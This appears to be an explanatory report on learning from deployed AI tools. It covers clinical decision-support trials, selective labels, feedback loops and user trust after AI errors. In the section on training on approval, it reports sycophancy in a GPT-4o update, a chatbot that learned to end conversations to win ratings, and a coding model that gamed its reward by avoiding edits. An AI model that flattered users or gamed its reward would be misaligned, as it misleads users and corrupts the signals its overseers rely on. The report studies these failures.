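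Many officers also failed to act on good advice. The experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered 72% of their decisions about the advice unjustified. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, and far more capable models now exist. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that alone would not make officers follow it.

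The groups may also have differed less than the design suggests. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended. If some officers who had used AI Consult in that study were assigned to work without it in the trial, they would have brought anything they had learned from it into the comparison group.

Even if the tool improved decisions, outcomes might barely change. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks, including many who receive the wrong treatment. Others get worse despite the right treatment, or because they cannot afford to complete it. Some mistakes, such as overlooking high blood pressure, cause harm years later.

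The earlier study implies that AI Consult prevents about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 14 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about five failures per 1,000 patients, which is close to the trial's adjusted estimate. If only one in 70 would have, the tool would prevent about one failure per 1,000 patients.

Outcomes that depend on patients' own judgement can make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic may be dissatisfied with an officer who rightly refuses it. If the patient returns still coughing, the visit might count as a treatment failure.

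### Why small effects need such large trials

A trial can detect a difference only if it stands out from chance variation. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² patients, where p is the average risk in the two groups and d is the difference between them. Because d is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

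Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. This would require about 2,400 patients per group if patients' results were independent. They aimed for 9,000 in total, partly because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each provides less information than an unrelated patient would. Detecting a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, would require about 11,000 patients per group, before allowing for this similarity.

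Hospital admissions and deaths are less open to interpretation than returning symptoms, but they are also much rarer. Only 31 patients in the main analysis, about 0.3%, died or went into hospital. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would require about 56,000 patients in each group, or more than 110,000 in total. Simulations for the trial also showed that it would need over 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

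Even a large, careful trial in live use may therefore not show a developer whether the tool helps patients. The trial showed that a large effect on treatment failure within two weeks is unlikely, but it could not rule out a small benefit or a rare but serious harm.

### Judging the notes or the patient

If outcomes are hard to measure, developers may have to rely on expert judgements of users' decisions. A study in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that these judgements can depend on whether the experts have seen the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. The workers then received feedback from an LLM and could revise the plan. Next, a physician independently examined and treated the same patient, so the LLM's advice never affected the patient's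 care. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which had been written after the feedback.

The health workers said that the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference well within the range of chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a necessary medicine, but the number of tests with little clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. Laboratory results showed that, with the feedback, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did. They were no better at detecting any of the three conditions.

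The researchers also asked academic physicians to review the records of 59 of these patients. The academic physicians found that the share of plans containing an error fell by 16 percentage points, while the physicians who had examined the same patients found a fall of only 4 points, which was not significant. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the cases partly because the ratings were extreme or had changed a lot. The academic reviewers may also have been right, since they had more training and placed more weight on treating high blood pressure. But an LLM can make a plan more thorough and consistent on paper without correcting what the health worker failed to notice or write down, and someone who reads only the notes is unlikely to spot these omissions.

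This casts some doubt on the error reductions at Penda, where reviewers also worked from the records, but it does not disprove them. Penda had spent months fitting its tool into officers' work and persuading them to use it, while the Nigerian tool was a prototype. The Nigerian health workers also said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many of the cases were probably too difficult for them even with help.

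The Nigerian study also tested whether users can filter out bad advice. The health workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations, but did only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. A silent trial could have measured how good the recommendations were, but not how poorly the health workers chose among them. Abaluck and colleagues measured this without letting the advice affect anyone's treatment, although they needed a second clinician to examine every patient.

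## Does data from live use make the next model better?

Live use produces a record of what users did with the model's advice, and developers can train the next version on that record. This works best when the record contains many examples of a mistake the developers already want to correct.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing a key, but too many suggestions were wrong and distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company retrained Tab on users' responses. In a simplified version of the method, the model scores 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it makes none. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average,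 so it is worth making only when p is above 25%. During training, the model varies its behaviour at random, and the software makes behaviour that scored points more likely. Cursor then releases the new version, collects responses to it and trains again, in a cycle of about two hours.

The company reported in September 2025 that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Assuming users typed about as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

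Cursor later used a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. It compared versions by giving them to different users at the same time (an A/B test). The gains were smaller. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%. These too are the company's own figures.

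Code editing is close to ideal for this kind of learning. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, users respond within seconds, and a bad suggestion wastes only a moment of their time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies more often deploy models trained by trial and error where repeated decisions produce dense records and frequent feedback. A hospital sees far fewer cases and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

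At least one medical model has figures from before and after live use, a commercial model that looks for breast cancer on mammograms in Moscow. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) tested successive versions on the same 100 mammograms. Before live use, the developer raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.81. The model then read almost 600,000 mammograms from 112 clinics in 2021 and 2022, while radiologists and testers sent the developer feedback. The AUC rose to 0.91 and then 0.94 with the next two updates, and was 0.91 in a final test. The average share of mammograms with technical faults, such as an image the model had failed to analyse, fell from 9% to 1%.

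Two of the study's authors work for the developer. More importantly, the developer changed the model's architecture and enlarged the training data, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from live use.

### Why returns diminish

With only 100 mammograms, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.91 is about 0.06 either way, so the last three results are indistinguishable. But a slowdown in progress would be normal. Random error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as much data. Developers also tend to correct common failures first, so the remaining ones are rarer. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 cases, collecting 100 examples of it takes about 100,000 cases.

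Some mistakes will persist however much data the developers collect, because the model lacks the information it would need to avoid them. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Abridge, a company whose software listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors correct the drafts, and the edited notes can then be used as training data. Using data from 30,000 appointments, the researchers estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain something that the model's inputs do not support. For example, a doctor may add a laboratory result that nobody mentioned aloud, and a model trained to reproduce that note learns to make up laboratory results.

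The researchers tested this using hospital records and another AI model that simulated doctors' edits to AI-written discharge summaries. Training on the raw edits brought the summaries closer to those that doctors had written, but also increased the amount of unsupported content. When the researchers removed edits that the patient's records did not support or that reflected personal style before training, they kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the increase in unsupported content. Because the edits were simulated, the size of the effect in real use is uncertain, but the problem is likely to affect any tool whose users have information that the tool lacks.

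Retraining can also be the wrong remedy. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the cause of a problem first. Converting the image files solved most of the kidney model's problem in Toronto without retraining. Fresh data is more clearly useful when patients or medical practice have changed. The same article cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset deteriorated over time. These came from several fields, so they do not show how often pathology tools will deteriorate.

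### The applicants who are always refused

More data does not help if it leaves out the people the model is wrong about. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 50%. The model scores 800 applicants at 80%, which is correct. The other 200 belong to a group in which 60% would repay, but the model scores them at 40%, so the lender refuses them all.

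Of the 800 borrowers, 640 repay, as predicted. The model therefore looks perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But 120 of the 200 people it turned away would also have repaid, and the lender has no record of this. Retraining on the 800 loans, or on 800,000 similar ones, would not reveal the mistake.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the true outcome is recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. It also affects judges, who learn whether a defendant commits another offence before trial only if they release the defendant, and doctors, who confirm a diagnosis only in patients they test. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy calculated only from observed outcomes may overstate a model's performance.

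*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that retraining on such data can preserve the original mistake. The paper uses real statistics on credit scores and repayment to simulate a new bank that needs 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit. The bank lends only to people above a chosen score, trains a model on the results, then uses the model to assess everyone. When the bank started with a cut-off of 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the model's decisions were essentially useless however much data it had collected. Some lower cut-offs led to nearly the best possible decisions.

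Starting with a lower cut-off only partly solves the problem, because the bank still never observes anyone below it. The researchers prove that the bank will never reach the best rule if its first rule is too strict and no update accepts a kind of person whom the previous rule refused. Some common training methods change a model only in response to errors, so they behave this way when the model makes no errors on its training data. Other methods may happen to extrapolate correctly from accepted applicants to refused ones, but the bank has no way of checking.

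Decision support has a partial safeguard, because a loan officer can approve someone the model would refuse, and the lender then learns whether that person repays. However, officers make exceptions for people who impress them, often for reasons they never record, so these borrowers may be more likely to repay than other applicants the model would refuse.

### Learning from random exceptions

The lender can correct the mistake by approving a few of the refused applicants at random. Suppose it approves 5% of them, or 10 of the 200, in each round. After ten rounds it has made 100 such loans, and about 60 have been repaid. This would be very unlikely if the true repayment rate were 40%, so the lender has good evidence that the model is wrong.

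The lender must also weight these loans correctly in training. They make up only about 1% of its 8,100 loans, although the group accounts for 20% of applicants. Since each borrower had a one in 20 chance of selection, the lender counts each of these loans 20 times, which restores the group's share to 20%. But a single unexpected default also counts 20 times, so estimates from small samples can swing widely.

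Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can learn the best rule from data from live use, provided that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. They reject complete randomisation, which in a court would mean releasing defendants by coin toss. One of their methods accepts everyone the model would approve and uses chance only for people below the model's cut-off.

Even so, about 40 of the 100 extra borrowers in the lending example default, which leaves them with debts and a damaged credit record and costs the lender money. If the model had been right about the group, about 60 would have defaulted. When a court releases defendants in order to learn, some of the harm falls on victims of further crimes, who had no say.

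The drawbacks come before the benefits. Kilbertus and colleagues also tested their method on records of defendants in Florida, with the decision-maker retraining after each batch of cases. Rules with some randomness did slightly worse at first, and their cumulative results took about 100 rounds to overtake those of a fixed cut-off. Whether it is fair to make worse decisions about people in the early rounds in order to learn is a separate, ethical question.

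A decision-maker can limit the losses from exceptions by making fewer of them as it learns. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best strategy for a lender whose applicants all look alike. If the estimated repayment rate after n loans is 60%, one more repayment raises the estimate by 0.4/(n + 1). That is 3.6 percentage points after 10 loans, but only 0.04 after 1,000. The lender should therefore be lenient at first and become stricter as outcomes accumulate. In an example where the lender needs 80% of loans repaid to break even, further learning brought little gain after about 100 outcomes.

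The best strategy also depends on how much the lender values future profits. If it values them less than immediate ones, it should eventually stop lending to a group that appears unprofitable, even though the group may only have been unlucky. A lender acting in its own interest may therefore never correct a mistaken refusal. A lender that values all profits equally over an unlimited future should always give applicants some chance of a loan.

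### When predictions change what happens

The examples so far have assumed that the model affects which outcomes the lender sees, but not the outcomes themselves. In practice, applicants may change their behaviour to qualify for a loan, and the loan may improve or damage their finances. Performative prediction is the study of models that change what they predict. Its basic theory shows that if people react mildly enough and developers see every outcome, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that no longer changes when retrained on the data it produces.

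*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails when developers see only the outcomes of people they accepted. In its simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. The model is so simple that any evidence in favour of people with the feature counts equally against those without it. Retraining on the accepted applicants' repayments therefore raises the default risk it predicts for the other 90%, and moves the model as far from the correct answer as its settings allow. This happens even though the loans don't affect anyone's behaviour.

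The researchers propose allowing for the worst plausible outcomes among refused applicants. They estimate a range for each person's chance of repaying, based on the results of similar people the lender accepted earlier, and train the model to perform well even at the unfavourable end of that range. They tested this in a simulation of 400 rounds, each with 100,000 applicants, in which the lender's decisions raised or lowered people's credit scores. The method came closer to a model trained on every outcome than the alternatives did, including ordinary retraining on accepted applicants.

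The method relies on knowing how sharply the chance of repayment can differ between similar people. With a fixed cut-off, a lender cannot learn this from the applicants it accepts, and in one test the researchers estimated it from a small number of people accepted at random. The method therefore reduces the need for random acceptances but does not remove it. Stability is also a modest goal, because a lender that charges high interest to people it expects to default may cause some of the defaults, and retraining would then confirm its predictions.

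A correct medical warning can look like a false alarm because, as Valdrighi and colleagues note, predicting a disease can prompt early treatment that prevents it. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 40 illnesses. The record now shows 20 ill patients and 80 apparent false alarms, although 20 of those 80 stayed well because of the alert. A model retrained on this record will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the retrained model will not flag them, and 40 in every 100 will become seriously ill. Retraining on those patients' records will then make the following version flag such patients again.

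This pushes the data in the opposite direction from the sepsis feedback loop, which makes alerts look more accurate than they are. Both can happen in the same hospital, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. (Prevented illnesses also make it harder to notice when a model has deteriorated.)

Recording who received treatment helps developers avoid counting every patient who stayed well as a false alarm. But they cannot train only on the untreated patients. Doctors often leave patients untreated because they seem likely to recover, so the model would underestimate the risk for everyone else. Data from a silent trial avoids this problem, as does data from a randomly chosen comparison group like the one at Penda Health, where the tool ran for half of the clinical officers without showing them its advice. Such a group can provide both training data and evidence of whether the tool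 works.

### Experts who have already seen the answer

Developers often use experts' judgements as training labels when the true outcome is slow or expensive to establish. If the experts see the model's output before recording their judgements, some of the model's mistakes can end up in the labels.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. A radiologist who would have read them all correctly alone sees the model's answers first and accepts 30 of the wrong ones. Measured against the radiologist's recorded answers, the model appears to be 93% accurate, when it is really 90%. The 30 wrong labels all repeat the model's own mistakes, so retraining on them reinforces those mistakes, whereas unrelated errors by radiologists would partly cancel out.

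The Moscow study had this weakness during live use. The model read each mammogram first, a radiologist read it second, and the researchers took the radiologist's conclusion as correct. Radiologists who volunteered feedback agreed with the model in 79% of 8,406 cases, but this figure doesn't show how often they were deferring to it. The AUC results are more trustworthy because two experts had separately labelled the 100 mammograms used in those tests, and biopsies had confirmed the cancers.

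Showing experts the model's answer is tempting because it saves them work. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a randomised study in which people searched medical notes for side effects of cancer treatment. They were substantially more efficient with AI assistance, which the researchers link to labels the system had filled in beforehand. A developer who wants to train on such labels needs to know how many people would have chosen the same ones without assistance.

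One solution is to ask users for their own judgement before showing them the model's. The health workers in Kano did this when they wrote a care plan before receiving the LLM's feedback. This takes extra time, so a busy hospital might do it only for a random sample of cases, or ask other experts to label a sample without seeing the model's output.

### Training on approval

Users' ratings are cheaper to collect than expert judgements, but they measure whether people liked an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used for most ChatGPT conversations. The new version was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

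In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, the ratings were probably only part of the cause. Before release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, and the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI therefore used user approval both to train the model and as evidence that it was ready for release.

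*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so about once in every 1,000 messages. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would receive hearts, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. Giving hearts a small weight raised their number by 10% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A larger weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%.

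Training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In the version with the larger weight, the share of such replies rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to justified refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

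Signals from users' behaviour have similar weaknesses. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on how often programmers accepted suggestions could favour many short, simple ones, so GitHub began to count how much of the accepted code programmers kept. Cursor's Composer model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the scoring. They argue that such exploits are more likely to be caught in live use than in simulated training, because users with real work to do will object.

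Data from live use could plausibly improve a model for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. Patients are less able to judge medical advice. In the 2025 study at Penda, patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones. A model rewarded for keeping patients satisfied could learn to recommend medicines they do not need.

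## How much trust do errors cost, and does it return?

Developers can learn from live use only while people keep using the model. Most research on how errors affect people's willingness to do so comes from short online experiments, in which volunteers work with a model that makes mistakes at planned points. The results depend partly on what the researchers measure.

Reported trust is what people say about a model, for instance by rating it from 1 to 5, while reliance is what they do with its advice. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) uses a common measure of reliance called the weight of advice. Participants make an estimate, see the model's, and may then revise their own. The weight is (final − initial) / (model's − initial). Someone who starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and moves to 60% gives the advice a weight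 of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, adopting it gives 1, and moving away from it gives a negative number.

How much people say they trust a model can differ widely from how much they rely on it. The health workers in Kano almost always said the tool helped them, but ignored most of its recommendations. Neither measure shows whether people rely on a model at the right times, since someone who accepts every recommendation, good or bad, has a weight of 1.

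### Five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured trust with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Paid volunteers saw 60 questions one at a time, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers, and volunteers had to rely on the stated confidence and the AI's record so far.

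In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time. Its confidence was informative, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A second group saw ten questions of this kind, then five that the AI answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly, while the control group bet 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. After the five errors, members of the second group gained 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

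The researchers also varied the number of confident errors from one to nine:

| Confident errors | Estimated drop in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 / after it (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 / after it | Gain per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 / 6.8 | 92% / 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 (not significant) | 6.2 / 6.4 | 87% / 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 84% / 82% | 5.0 |
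| 5 | 1.4 | 5.4 / 5.3 | 86% / 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 80% / 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.6 / 5.8 | 72% / 84% | 2.9 |

A single error may have made no difference. With more than five errors, bets fell no further, but gains continued to fall because people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That ability partly returned. After nine errors, volunteers judged 72% of answers correctly up to question 40 and 84% after that, but their bets hardly recovered. In the group with five errors, people's judgement in the last 20 questions was nearly as good as the control group's, but they still bet about a fifth less.

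Each group had only 27 to 39 people, which may be why three errors seem to have reduced trust less than one did. The volunteers had reason to stay cautious, since nobody told them that the run of errors was over. They could also bet on the AI being wrong, so a small bet shows that someone was unsure how to interpret the AI, which is not quite the same as rejecting its advice.

Another group saw five correct answers with a stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. These reduced bets less than the confident errors did, but the effect on earnings was almost as large, with gains of 4.2 cents per question. A developer who makes a model sound hesitant in order to protect trust may therefore lose much of the benefit of its correct advice.

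Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. If clinicians react similarly, a hospital tool's failures on one condition could make them rely on it less for conditions it handles well.

### Do people abandon a model that errs?

The best-known evidence that errors reduce trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. First, some participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some saw the results of their own forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten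 more students.

Across the studies that used this task, people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. Their average confidence in it was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.1 among those who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. In a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, people's error was almost twice the model's, and the aversion was weaker but still present.

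These participants had to choose either the model or themselves for all the forecasts, whereas someone using decision support can accept one recommendation and reject the next. The later paper *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The original result therefore probably overstates how readily users of decision support would abandon it.

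By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people favour algorithms at first but change their minds after seeing them make mistakes.

Two experiments by Ahn and colleagues, with 1,511 participants in total, are harder to reconcile with aversion. Participants predicted whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing those of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some also learned after each case what the couple had decided. This feedback revealed the AI's mistakes, yet it raised the average weight participants gave the AI's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Perhaps people are more forgiving when they can adjust their own estimate than when they must hand over the decision.

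When participants had followed the AI and found that their first guess was closer, they relied on it less in later cases and sometimes moved away from its advice. Learning the outcomes made their use of the advice more erratic, even though average reliance was higher. It roughly doubled the share of revisions that went against the advice, from 3.2% to 6.6%, and raised the share that overshot the AI's prediction from 8.5% to 21.3%.

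Larger reviews suggest that general aversion to AI is modest and depends on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which it argues is often an artefact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, which medicine often requires. But both reviews mainly concern how people feel about AI compared with humans, so they offer little evidence of how much trust people lose after a particular mistake.

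### Severe errors, late errors and corrected experts

The betting game treated all errors as equally serious. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the severity of a mistake and its timing. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images. In most groups, it made one false alarm, which was either mild or severe and came first, last or somewhere in between. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

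Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. One participant said the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error.

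The effect of an error's timing may be short-lived. People who saw the error last gave their ratings immediately afterwards, while those who saw it first watched 13 correct classifications before giving theirs. A hospital that surveys its staff the day after a serious incident may therefore get a much worse result than it would a month later. The researchers tested only false alarms, so they could not compare their effect with that of a missed threat.

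A model can also affect trust in the person it advises. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 volunteers plan a university timetable with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and later caught the mistake unaided, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic correction from the AI. All the volunteers ended up with a valid timetable.

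Volunteers had less trust in advisers who had made a mistake and were less willing to use them again. The AI gained no trust by catching the mistake, but it was never wrong, which may have left little room for opinions of it to vary. How the mistake came to light made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to rule out a modest one.

The volunteers in this experiment resemble patients more than doctors. If patients react the same way, they would hold a mistake against a doctor when a tool corrects it in front of them, but give the tool no credit for preventing harm. Doctors would then have a reason to hide the tool's advice from patients, or not to ask for it.

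### When a better model makes worse decisions

Trust can also suffer when developers improve a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that users gradually learn when a model is reliable, and that an update can make this knowledge wrong.

Suppose a model advises doctors on 1,000 cases. It is right in 690 of the 700 straightforward ones, but in only 110 of the 300 complicated ones. The doctors have noticed this, so they follow the model in straightforward cases and decide for themselves in complicated ones, where they are right 240 times. Together they get 930 cases right, compared with 800 for the model alone.

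The developer then releases a new version that is right in 630 straightforward cases and 250 complicated ones, raising its accuracy from 80% to 88%. If the doctors keep their habits, they accept 60 new mistakes and ignore its better advice on complicated cases, so the joint total falls to 870. Even if they learn to follow the new version in every case, the total is only 880, because its mistakes are now harder to anticipate.

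Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it agrees with users' earlier experience of the model. A simple measure is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the new version in the example gets only those 60 of the earlier successes wrong, its compatibility is 740/800, or 92.5%. Even with this score, all the new errors occur where the doctors have stopped checking. Using data from three high-stakes fields, the researchers found that current training methods did not produce compatible updates.

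They propose penalising new errors during training. Ordinary training minimises a measure of error, L, across all cases. The modified version minimises L + λD, where D measures the error on cases the old model got right and λ sets how much extra weight those cases receive. Raising λ reduces new errors but can prevent the model from improving elsewhere.

In the example, training with the penalty might produce a version that gets 695 straightforward cases and 165 complicated ones right. Its accuracy would be 86%, two percentage points lower than the ordinary update's, but doctors who kept their habits would get 935 cases right instead of 870. The loss of accuracy will vary between datasets. It can be small when several possible models are about equally accurate but fail on different cases, and it grows as the developer insists on keeping more of the old model's successes.

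A uniform penalty is also somewhat wasteful because it protects the 110 complicated cases that the old version got right, even though the doctors were ignoring its advice on them. A developer with records of which advice users followed could apply the penalty mainly to the cases where they followed it. The calculation also assumes that users' habits persist, so the benefit is smaller if they quickly learn how the new version behaves.

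### From volunteers to clinicians

Experiments with paid volunteers are a reasonable way to compare kinds of error, but a poor guide to how long a doctor's distrust will last. The betting game took less than seven minutes on average. Players learned at once whether the AI was right and could lose at most 10 cents on a question. Clinicians may use a tool for years, often without finding out whether its advice was correct, and a mistake can harm a patient and damage the clinician's career. Dhuliawala and colleagues themselves suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

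Professionals also have other information, which should make mistakes easier to spot. A doctor who doubts an alert can examine the patient, while the volunteers could not check an answer. Expertise may also make people more confident in their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people with more expertise relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse as a result.

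Records from hospitals and clinics show what professionals do, but often not why. Similar override rates can reflect sound judgement about one kind of alert and dangerous neglect of another. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts about prescriptions, of which clinicians overrode just over half. They overrode about 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of kidney function warnings. But when the researchers reviewed the overrides, they judged 92% of those for allergies appropriate and only 12% of those for kidney function.

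Users may ignore advice for reasons other than its past errors, so low reliance doesn't show that errors have driven them away. Penda's clinical officers often disregarded red alerts that experts considered sound. An officer may have a queue of patients, for example, or may have already explained a treatment. Laboratory experiments remove most of these other reasons.

Experience with an imperfect alert can even go together with greater use. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports on two years of use of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning alert for sepsis, at five US hospitals. Physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, although they confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely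 to respond to a later one, and more likely to confirm it when the patient did have sepsis.

Selection may partly explain why this seems to contradict the findings on algorithm aversion. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to gain experience with TREWS, so those who disliked it may have avoided it from the start, leaving the more willing ones to build up experience. A false alarm may also reduce trust less when clinicians expect many of them and can dismiss one quickly. The study is good evidence that clinicians can keep using a tool despite frequent false alarms, but weaker evidence that using it builds trust.

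### Which repairs work?

Confidence figures that match the AI's actual accuracy have the best support among the remedies researchers have tested. In the control group of the betting game, the AI was right only about 70% of the time, but volunteers correctly judged around 90% of its answers because they could tell from its confidence when to doubt it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is misleading. They asked 126 people to identify US cities from photographs, then let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's. The AI was 70% accurate throughout, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its accuracy, 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5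 when it was underconfident. Only about a quarter of the people with an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident.

Warning people that an AI's confidence was miscalibrated did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and showed them the correct answers during ten practice tasks. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. Among those with an overconfident AI, the rate of accepting wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but the rate of rejecting correct advice rose from 73% to 80%. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly better than without the warning. People had stopped trusting the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. Developers should still warn users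 about known faults, but should not rely on warnings instead of correcting the confidence figures.

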